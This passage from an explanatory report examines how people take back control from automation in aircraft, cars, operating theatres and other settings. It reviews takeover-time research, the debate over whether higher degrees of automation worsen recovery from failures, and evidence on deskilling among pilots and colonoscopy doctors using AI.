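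Scientific American describes the crash as mode confusion because it says the pilots did not know they had lost stall protection. That may be true of the pilot who was flying, but the other pilot read out a message about the loss of protection within about 20 seconds. Loss of situation awareness is a better description. The crew could see that the nose was up, the engines were at high power and the aircraft was losing thousands of feet a minute, but they never concluded from these facts that it had stalled.

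Four minutes slightly overstates how long they had. They made the decisive mistakes in the first minute, and once the aircraft had fully stalled, they could have recovered only by pushing the nose down firmly and losing a lot of height. Still, other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar icing and kept control. Extra time helps only someone who can work out what is happening, and Hart points out that these pilots had never practised that failure at cruising altitude, or flown by hand there, even in a simulator.

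### Seconds on the road

A driver seldom has minutes to take back control. Stephen Casner, the NASA psychologist, told Scientific American that when something appears in front of a car, the driver has about one second.

Researchers usually measure takeover time from when the car asks the driver to take over, or when a hazard appears, until the driver first brakes or steers. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already taken over in the same experiment. They were slower if they were holding a phone or tablet, or if the request appeared on a screen without a sound or vibration. Most of these experiments took place in simulators, before ordinary drivers could buy a car that let them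 look away from the road.

The distance that a car covers in that time is easy to work out:

distance before the driver responds = speed × takeover time

At 70 mph, a car travels 31.3 metres per second, so it covers about 94 metres in three seconds. With hard braking on a dry road, it needs roughly another 70 metres to stop. A driver who takes three seconds to respond therefore needs about 160 metres to stop before reaching a stationary lorry, and one who takes eight seconds needs about 320 metres.

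The average takeover time is the wrong number for a designer to use, because many drivers are slower. In a 2017 simulator experiment, Eriksson and Stanton let 26 drivers take over at their own pace, with no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The slowest would presumably have been quicker in an emergency, but the spread shows how long some people take when they can choose.

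The first touch of the wheel or pedals is also weak evidence that the driver understands the situation. Someone can grab the wheel within a second and swerve into a car in the next lane. Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel more than a kilometre.

Newer research suggests that these averages are less general than they once seemed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that studies disagree about how partial automation affects drivers' workload and how much they look away from the road. Drivers may therefore start a takeover in very different states. In 2024 Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found that many tested similar takeover scenarios,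 which may not represent the variety of real failures. Skraaning and Jamieson, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, cite the review as evidence that experimenters rely on too few kinds of failure.

Many experiments include a clear request to take over, but a partially automated car may not detect that it needs help. The two Fords that hit stationary vehicles in 2024 did not brake for them, and neither driver received a request to take over from which a response could be timed. For such crashes, the relevant time starts when an attentive driver could have seen the hazard, and it includes any time the driver spends assuming that the car will respond.

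### What drivers believe the car is doing

Partially automated cars have modes too. A car may stop steering when the lane markings fade but still hold its speed, with only a small change on the dashboard. Adaptive cruise control may switch itself off below a certain speed. A driver who misses either change makes much the same mistake as the Asiana pilot, believing that the car is still steering or controlling its speed when it has stopped.

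In 2019 the IIHS showed 80 people videos of a Mercedes dashboard, filmed from the driver's seat. Many did not understand why the lane centering had become inactive. The designers had put the information on the display, as Boeing had put "hold" on the instrument panel, but people did not always take it in.

Drivers may also misunderstand what a feature does when it is working normally. Depending on the manufacturer, a "lane-keeping" system may steer continuously, push the car back only when it starts to drift out of its lane, or just sound a warning. Someone who borrows or rents a car can easily assume it works like their own.

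Product names can add to the confusion. In another 2019 study, the IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five partial automation systems, giving only their names. Of those asked about Tesla's Autopilot, 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other systems. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that the name was misleading, and Tesla later stopped using it to market cars in the state.

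A better name may not solve much, though, because people's everyday experience with a system probably shapes their beliefs more than its name does. That survey measured what people inferred from a name, and most of them had never used the system. When the IIHS surveyed regular users in 2022, 53 percent of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. "Super Cruise" sounds less automated than "Autopilot", but the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

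Cars have one big advantage over airliners here. A driver who is unsure which features are on can resolve the doubt by steering and braking. The danger is greatest for drivers who have no doubt, because they see no reason to intervene.

### Cars that let the driver look away

A Level 3 car lets the driver look away, so it needs a way to return control to the driver. The United Nations rules for such systems, which apply in Europe and Japan, require the car to ask the driver to take over and to keep driving safely while it waits. It must give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it starts slowing to a stop, except in an emergency or after a severe failure.

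Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, uses lights, sounds and tugs on the seat belt to get the driver's attention. If the driver does not respond, the car brakes to a stop with its hazard lights on. The system at first worked only in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and Mercedes later raised the limit in Germany to 95 km/h. A car covers about 170 metres in ten seconds at 60 km/h, and about 260 metres at 95 km/h.

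With this arrangement, the driver does not have to notice the problem and usually has enough time to act. It also allows for a driver who has fallen asleep, whereas a partially automated car that fails to detect a stopped vehicle depends entirely on its driver. But the driver still has to work out what is happening after perhaps half an hour of watching a film, and ten seconds is well short of the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers in Merat's study needed before they could steer steadily. Stopping in a motorway lane is also risky.

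There is little evidence from real roads on how well this works, because few people have owned such a car. Honda leased about 100 of them in Japan from 2021, and BMW began selling a low-speed system in Germany in 2024. When Mercedes revised its flagship S-Class in early 2026, it left out Drive Pilot, reportedly because demand was weak and the system was expensive. Level 3 cars have therefore become harder to buy in 2026, though General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system in 2028. Meanwhile, driverless taxis, which never hand control to a passenger, have spread.

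### Operating theatres, scanning rooms and classrooms

Anaesthesia is the part of medicine most like flying an aircraft. A patient under general anaesthesia often cannot breathe unaided, so a ventilator breathes for them while pumps deliver drugs. If the ventilator stops, the anaesthetist typically has a few minutes before lack of oxygen causes harm, and less time with a small child or someone with diseased lungs. As in an aircraft, the process cannot stop while people work out what has gone wrong, and the person who takes over is a trained specialist.

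Mode confusion can occur here too. Anaesthetists can switch many machines between the ventilator and a hand-squeezed bag, and a patient may get no breaths if the anaesthetist wrongly believes that the ventilator is running. On a drug pump, the same number means different doses in millilitres per hour and milligrams per hour, so a clinician can make the kind of slip that may have caused the Strasbourg crash. But anaesthetists have a fallback that pilots lack. If the ventilator does something inexplicable, the anaesthetist can disconnect it, ventilate the patient by hand and look for the cause afterwards.

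A surgeon usually holds the instruments or controls them directly, so there is less control to take back. But a navigation system that shows where an instrument is inside the body can mislead the surgeon. If the instrument damages a blood vessel, the surgeon may have only seconds to react, though at other times the surgeon can stop and check.

Reading scans is different because the image does not change while the radiologist thinks, and if the software crashes, the radiologist can read the scan without it. A hospital that relied on software to pick out urgent scans might face a backlog after a failure, but it would have hours to rearrange the work. The greater danger in radiology is wrong advice that nobody questions. Research on takeover times is therefore relevant to operating theatres and intensive care units but hardly at all to radiology.

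Patients sometimes have to take over as well. When an automated insulin pump stops adjusting the dose, perhaps because it has lost the signal from its glucose sensor, it typically returns to a preset rate and sounds an alert. The patient often has an hour or more to respond, but may be asleep and, like a driver, lacks the professional training of an anaesthetist.

Takeover has no close counterpart in a classroom, because nothing there keeps moving when the machine stops. If a chatbot goes offline halfway through an essay, the teacher can extend the deadline, and if marking software fails, the teacher can mark the work the next day. An exam without AI is a little like a takeover because the pupil has to work alone, but the pupil knows the date in advance, and the exam tests whether they have learned the subject, not how quickly they can work out what a machine was doing.

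### Whether more automation makes recovery worse

Many researchers think these takeover problems follow a general rule that automating more of a task improves performance when the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, calls this the lumberjack analogy. Automation might make recovery worse by reducing people's awareness, readiness to intervene or skill. If the rule is right, designers have to choose between performance on ordinary days and on the rare days when the automation fails.

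"More automation" here means that a machine does more of a given stage of the work or takes on later stages, such as choosing an action and carrying it out. Researchers call the combination of the two the degree of automation.

In a typical experiment on this question, Kaber and Endsley had thirty students try to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. The computer's role varied over ten levels, from none to full automation. In some trials, the computer handed the whole task back to the student three times in ten minutes, for one minute each time. In normal operation, students eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. They eliminated fewer when the computer also helped to devise the strategy, so more automation was not always better, even when it worked.

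In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments on the degree of automation. Few of the experiments reported results in a comparable form, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one from least to most automated and compared this with the ranking of people's performance. The correlation could range from +1, if more automation always went with better performance, to −1, if it always went with worse. It averaged 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and −0.29 for situation awareness. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarised these results as support for the trade-off in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, but conceded that few of the studies had involved real operators in complex settings.

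One of the 18 experiments came from space research. Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm in routine and abnormal conditions. The experiment showed some of the largest benefits from automation in routine work and one of the largest losses of awareness.

The harm seemed to be greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. This suggests that designers should let the machine describe the situation but leave the choice to the person. Hospital software, for example, could point out a falling blood pressure without selecting the drug. But the figure appears to rest on only two experiments, so the rule is promising but not yet established.

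Jamieson and Skraaning, who had already criticised the 18 experiments for relying mostly on students, tested the trade-off on licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). The crews carried out test procedures on a pressure-relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the failure, and their measured situation awareness went up.

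Jamieson and Skraaning had found little sign of the trade-off in earlier control-room experiments either. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes one in which automation brought a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when a crew had lost track of events and found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the crew had kept up. After experts examined the 17 cases more closely, they concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. In another experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming recovery, but most of the participants were engineers and worked alone, so it did not test licensed crews.

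Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the 2020 study:

- The part that failed was a valve in the plant, not the automation that was helping the crew. An aid that keeps working may well help people to handle a broken valve.
- The test of situation awareness asked operators how important various measurements were, not what the measurements were at the time.
- The operators themselves reported more difficulty in keeping up with events when the automation did more, which is what the trade-off predicts.
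- Only eight crews took part, too few to rule out a real effect.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with recovery.

The objection about awareness is the most convincing. The Asiana crew surely knew that airspeed was important, but a pilot can know that without knowing that it has dropped to 112 knots. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson replied to critics of their measure that no measure of situation awareness has been adequately validated for this kind of work. They may be right, but that is also a reason to put little weight on their finding that awareness improved.

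The small number of crews is also a serious weakness. Finding no significant difference among eight crews does not show that there is none. The operators' own reports deserve some weight, since experienced people may sense that they are losing track of what is happening before it affects their results.

The objection about the valve is weaker than it looks, because if only a failure of the automation itself counts, the two air crashes described above would hardly count either. Ice blocked the speed probes of Air France 447, and the autopilot disconnected as its designers intended. On Asiana 214, nothing failed. Skraaning and Jamieson argue that experimenters should use more realistic failures of this sort, because much of the research relies on automation that suddenly stops working for no apparent reason. Several researchers who responded to them agreed.

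Wickens and colleagues concluded that it is still unclear whether the trade-off holds in complex real work, which seems fair. Jamieson and Skraaning have argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one may not predict what happens in the other, no matter how many students take part. *Novices as models of expert operators* gives some reason to be less pessimistic, since it found that students could stand in for nuclear operators in research on workload. Its experiments had not yet covered automation, however.

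If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, the trade-off may be weak or absent in nuclear control rooms, where licensed crews know the plant, work as a team and have time to discuss what they see. It could still hold for drivers, who have none of these advantages and are more like the students in the laboratory. Anaesthetists fall in between, since they have the expertise and often have colleagues in the room, but do not always have time for discussion.

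The dispute's implications for chatbots are harder to determine. *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* (2026) points out that generative AI can take over all the stages at once, from gathering information to specifying the action, and argues that the older findings came only from trained operators doing well-defined work. Most of the 18 experiments used students with a little practice, so the lack of training is less new than the paper suggests. A bigger difference is that the work is open-ended. Kaber and Endsley could count how many boxes a student eliminated with and without the computer's help, but people ask a chatbot for almost anything, and often nobody can tell when it has failed.

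## Losing a skill through lack of practice

Automation can take away the practice that keeps a person good at a job, so they may understand exactly what a machine has stopped doing and still take over badly. This loss of skill is called deskilling. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, distinguishes it from never-skilling, the failure to learn a skill in the first place, which mostly threatens trainees and pupils. The word also has an older meaning. In 1974 Harry Braverman used it for the division of skilled work into simple, standard tasks, which takes the skill out of a job even if no worker forgets anything.

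Deskilling is hard to demonstrate. Someone who does badly without the machine may never have been better, may be paying less attention than usual, or may have been given a harder case. A convincing study would test the same people before and after automation and show that those who lost the most practice declined the most. The best-known studies of pilots and doctors each do only part of this.

### What pilots remember

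Flying on instruments takes hand-eye skills, such as scanning the dials and moving the controls. It also takes cognitive skills, such as remembering the next step in a procedure, picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something is wrong.

In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that pilots who had learned the hand-eye skills well kept most of them, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. The rules for pilots reflect this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly by sight without passengers, but loses the right to fly on instruments after only six months.

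Airline pilots, though, fly constantly, with automation handling much of the flying. They are supposed to monitor what it does, which might preserve their skills. To test this, Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a full simulator for about five hours. All 16 had trained thoroughly in flying by hand. Eleven said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but only two practised with the flight director off as well. The flight director calculates and displays the control movements needed, so a pilot who follows it moves the controls but uses little judgment.

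The pilots followed a programmed route in three conditions. In the first, the autopilot flew. In the second, the pilot flew by hand but followed the flight director, and the auto-throttle managed the speed. In the third, the pilot flew by hand from the basic instruments. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. They tested the autopilot only on the arrival because they expected it to perform much the same throughout.

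| | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed errors, arrival | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Altitude errors, arrival | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Speed errors, approach | Not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Altitude errors, approach | Not tested | 0% | 0% |
| Speed errors, climbing away from an abandoned landing | Not tested | 6% | 38% |
| Altitude errors, climbing away from an abandoned landing | Not tested | 0% | 6% |
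| Thoughts unrelated to the flight | 20.0% | 11.7% | 6.9% |

The only statistically significant difference in errors was the jump in speed errors, from 6 to 38 percent, when pilots climbed away from an abandoned landing on basic instruments. Pilots have a lot to do in those few minutes, and some evidently could not keep up. On the approach, the few pilots who drifted off the path noticed quickly and abandoned the landing, as they should. The 23 percent on arrival may have less to do with lost skill than with the auto-throttle, which Casner and colleagues suspect pilots don't fully understand when they use it without the autopilot. The Asiana crew at San Francisco had also switched off their autopilot and misunderstood their auto-throttle.

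Pilots' minds wandered less when they had more to do, as the last row of the table shows. But pilots whose minds wandered more did not make more errors of speed, altitude or course, which suggests that well-practised flying skills need little conscious attention.

Navigation went much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had the pilots find their way by radio beacon, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. They remembered how to work the equipment. Of the 16 pilots, 15 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it. But they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three went below the minimum safe height for the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the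 exercise without an error.

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of them. A second pilot sat alongside, instructed not to point anything out. When the pilot's altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. Seven of those who did check also strayed. When the heading indicator went wrong, only nine pilots identified the fault.

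In the last test every airspeed reading was false, much as on Air France 447. Fifteen pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. At the first warning 14 correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots had the problem under control after at most two warnings, while the other half had between four and 13. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures.

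These pilots could still control the aircraft, but they were much worse at navigating and dealing with faults. Those skills are less visible and arguably the ones a crew needs most when the automation fails. The common claim that automation makes pilots forget how to fly is therefore mostly wrong if "fly" means controlling the aircraft.

*Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) correctly distinguishes the two kinds of skill but misreports the result. It credits Casner's team with finding that cognitive skills decline by about 30 percent over four months without practice. The team tested each pilot in only one visit, so it could not have measured a decline over any period, and the four months seem to come from the 1971 experiment. Leonidov uses the figure in a formula for how often pilots should train. At that rate, a pilot would fall below Leonidov's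 minimum of 80 percent of full skill in about two and a half months, but no measurement supports this estimate.

The experiment also can't prove that automation caused the navigation errors. It had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon, and nobody had tested these 16 when they were younger. Navigating by beacon around an airport most of them had never flown to may just be harder than holding a speed. The best evidence for a link with automation is that pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think these pilots had stopped following what the computer was doing and so lost the habit of doing it themselves. But people who find it hard to concentrate may do worse at difficult tasks whatever their history with automation.

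The researchers warn that their encouraging findings about control skills may not hold if airlines cut back on training in flying by hand. All 16 pilots had learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation. Bainbridge made the same point in 1983 about plant operators who had started work before computers were introduced.

### How much recent flying matters

Researchers who measure flying more precisely do find some loss of skill. In 2010 Ebbatson and colleagues reported that airline pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to how much they had flown recently. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precise approach by hand using the basic instruments. Recent practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flying hours or time since flight school did, according to Gan and Gan (2026) in *Maintaining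 Human Verification Capacity under Automation*.

That study's subtitle states that automation "erodes" fine-motor skills, but a comparison between different pilots cannot establish this. *Stirring the Pot*, a related study that compared captains and first officers on short-haul and long-haul fleets, found the strongest link between recent practice and fine control in long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they would land less often than short-haul pilots even without autopilots. Automation and long routes both reduce practice, and these comparisons do not separate their effects.

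The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They performed all five below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence, although they believed they were still highly skilled.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Casner's team counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, so a pilot could fly less accurately than before and still stay within the 10-knot limit. A 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues of research on skill retention found that people lose cognitive skills and skills that demand accuracy faster than physical ones. That would explain why pilots can still keep an aircraft under control when they can no longer fly it as precisely.

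### Doctors who search for polyps with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor threads a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

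*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. As part of a trial, the system was then on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, while the doctors got used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

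Before AI arrived, they found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795). After it arrived, they found one in 22.4 percent of examinations on days without it (145 of 648). The fall was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

There are several other possible explanations:

- **Workload.** In January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. A hurried doctor finds less, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.
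- **Different patients.** The later patients were about three years younger, which would lower the rate. More of them were men, which would raise it. The adjustment covers these differences, but not others that nobody recorded.
- **Chance.** The two centres with the highest rates at the start fell the most, as one would expect if part of their early success had been luck.
- **Season.** The review *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the two periods fell at different times of year. It found only this one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill through AI.

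Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations without AI in the later period, and the number of unaided examinations in the study fell by less than a fifth. Pilots kept their hand-eye skills through four months without any flying, so doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have lost theirs in three months of slightly reduced practice.

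A change in habits is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to advice become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when deciding without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who commented on the study, take this to mean that doctors wait for the AI's markings instead of searching the bowel themselves. A doctor who kept that habit when working without AI would miss things without having lost any ability. Patients would be just as badly off, but a reminder to search properly might help where more practice would not.

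The harm to patients is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to be reassuring, but the doctors may have been missing mainly small growths.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots polyps, they argue, a doctor can spend more attention on exposing every fold of the bowel and judging what the AI finds, and this is unsafe only if hospitals let the remaining unaided skills lapse. That may be a sensible division of labour, but the Polish results do not show that the doctors got better at anything. On days with AI they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which was no improvement on the 28.4 percent they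 had managed before it came.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials. They also repeated that earlier randomised trials could exaggerate the benefit of AI. Those trials compare examinations with and without AI, often by the same doctors, so the benefit would look too large if using AI had made the doctors worse without it. In the Polish data, AI seems to add about 3 points compared with AI-free days in the same months, but to subtract about 3 compared with the period before AI.

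*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), the main follow-up so far, found no deskilling. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjustment, the only statistically significant change was the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI. Between the first and last periods, three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

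Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies found different results because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the effect wears off once doctors stop using AI, which fits a bad habit better than a lost skill. But the Norwegian doctors may also have lost some skill and regained it through practice in the last period.

The Norwegian result does not rule out a real decline. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones a less careful doctor misses.

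The results of a Japanese team led by Okumura are harder to explain this way. Their doctors worked both with and without AI throughout a three-year study, as the Polish doctors did over three months, but their unaided detection did not decline. In *Reply to Henry and East*, published in February 2026, the team suggests that some doctors learned from the AI and got better at working without it. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and that improvement might hide a loss of skill.

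The evidence that AI has already deskilled experienced doctors is weak. The Polish study is a good reason to keep measuring how well doctors perform without AI, but it does not reliably predict how much skill anyone will lose.

### Drivers and passengers

The driving studies described earlier did not test whether people drive worse unaided after months of using automation. The insurance data show no rise in crashes among cars with partial automation, which counts against a large and rapid loss of skill, but those drivers could have had plenty of practice driving unaided. A direct test would measure people's unaided driving before they bought a car with partial automation and again a year or two later, and compare the change with that of people who bought an ordinary car.

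If drivers resemble pilots, they should keep the ability to steer and brake for a long time. They are more likely to get worse at anticipating hazards, such as noticing that a parked van hides a crossing or that the car ahead is about to change lanes. Drivers anticipate hazards much as pilots keep track of the flight, and a driver who lets the car handle motorway traffic may stop doing so there, even while holding the wheel. But the comparison is rough, because pilots navigate by deliberate steps that they can forget, whereas much of a driver's anticipation is automatic after years of practice.

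People who only ride in driverless cars can lose all their driving skill without endangering anyone, just as most people today can safely live without knowing how to handle a horse. The loss becomes a problem if they still drive occasionally. Someone who takes driverless taxis around town may drive only in unfamiliar or difficult conditions, such as in a rented car on holiday or in a borrowed one when a snowstorm has stopped the taxis. A driving licence generally stays valid however long its holder has gone without driving.

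Even if drivers lose skill through lack of practice, they could cause less total harm than today because they would drive less. Someone who cuts their driving by 90 percent would have to become ten times as dangerous per mile to cause as many crashes as before. Airline pilots whose skills have faded still fly as many people as before, so their passengers get no such benefit.

### How a better machine can leave people less prepared

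So far deskilling has looked accidental, but Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, show mathematically how an organisation could cause it on purpose by making a sensible decision about what to spend on practice.

In their model, staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. They start with a little evidence that anyone could use, and their own skill and the checker each add more. The share of errors they detect depends on the total:

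evidence = 0.25 + human skill + checker's contribution

share of errors detected = Φ(√evidence − 1.645)

Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve, and 1.645 is the threshold that limits false alarms to 5 percent. Skill fades by 15 percent each period unless the organisation renews it through training or by having staff do some routine work by hand. The organisation chooses the amount of renewal that minimises its total costs, including the expense of renewal and the harm from errors it misses. Gan and Gan calculated the result for three checkers of different quality, each after a long spell without a breakdown.

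| Checker | Checker's contribution | Skill the staff keep | Detected while it works | Detected when it first fails | Detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the evidence adds up to 16.73. Its square root, 4.09, is so far above the threshold that more human skill would hardly catch any more errors, so the organisation stops routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, the evidence drops to 0.73 and its square root to 0.85, and staff miss nearly four errors in five. An organisation with the weakest checker needs skilled staff every day, so it still has them when the checker fails.

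Unlike the people in the earlier example who stop watching a reliable system, the staff here pay full attention. The managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full consequences of any errors. The organisation is still right to want the better checker, because over a long run that includes both working periods and breakdowns, it misses 8.8 percent of errors with the best checker and 15.0 percent with the weakest. During breakdowns alone, however, it misses 41.3 percent with the best and 23.0 percent with the weakest.

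The size of these effects depends on numbers that Gan and Gan chose as an illustration and did not estimate from any real workplace. They assume that the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, that each breakdown lasts about eight periods on average, that the checker contributes nothing during a breakdown, and that everyone knows at once when it has failed. A period could be a week or a year. The 21.5 percent is a worst case, since it follows a long time without a breakdown. On average, the organisation with the best checker detects about 28 percent of errors in the first period of a breakdown.

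The direction of the result is more robust, and depends mainly on the assumption that human skill matters less when the checker is better. That assumption could be false if skilled people get more out of a good tool than unskilled people do, as an expert might from a chatbot whose mistakes they can recognise. The result could also be wrong if practice takes little time or effort, or if ordinary work with the checker keeps people's skills up. The model does not show that any hospital or airline has behaved this way, and Gan and Gan say that neither the colonoscopy study nor the aviation research isolates the mechanism.

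The model also suggests two remedies. An organisation could set a minimum level of unaided detection rather than leave it to a calculation of average costs. If staff must always be able to catch at least half of the errors on their own, the organisation's costs rise by about 15 percent with the best checker and not at all with the other two. The organisation could also accept more false alarms during a breakdown. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent increases the share of errors caught by staff who work with the best checker from 21.5 to 50.6 percent, because they flag anything even slightly doubtful.

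A promise to retrain people after a failure is much less useful. Suppose skill fades by 10 percent a period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. Staff who have exactly the skill they need when the checker fails will have only 73 percent of it three periods later. They would have to start with 37 percent more skill than they need to stay above the minimum until the training takes effect.

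### Rules that require practice

Some regulators already set a minimum amount of practice. To fly passengers, a US airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A licensed operator of a US nuclear reactor must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shifts before working unsupervised again. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, in a simulator where necessary.

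The reactor rules seem better designed. Three landings exercise mainly hand-eye skills, which last fairly well, and give a pilot little practice at the skills that pilots forget, such as navigating without the computer or diagnosing a fault. Pilots also take regular simulator tests, but Leonidov reports that these usually include only short stretches of manual flying, and that the rules do not require pilots to practise it between annual checks.

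The US regulator, the FAA, has relied on encouragement to keep pilots practising hand flying in general. In January 2013 it urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, both in training and on ordinary flights, because it had seen an increase in handling errors. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who train to use and monitor automation also stay proficient at manual flying. The FAA was also not well placed to find out how often pilots flew by hand, so it could not tell whether its advice was being followed.

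### Unaided practice for clinicians

Ong and colleagues propose a similar minimum for doctors who use AI, with quotas of cases they handle without it. These cases would keep doctors' skills up and show whether their unaided performance was slipping. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and to audit doctors' results separately with and without it.

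One objection to having doctors practise without AI is that their patients may get worse care. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that is right, a clinic that did one examination in ten without AI would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per thousand. An airline that has a pilot land by hand on a clear day takes a much smaller risk, because a second pilot is watching and the crew can abandon the landing.

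Doing colonoscopies without AI probably harms patients less than it first appears. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that most of the extra adenomas AI finds are tiny, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths. Experienced doctors also seem to gain little from it. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial with highly experienced doctors, found no benefit. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports a trial at centres that already had high detection rates. AI did not significantly raise the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, though it did help junior doctors. So the doctors with the most skill to lose can practise without AI with little harm to their patients.

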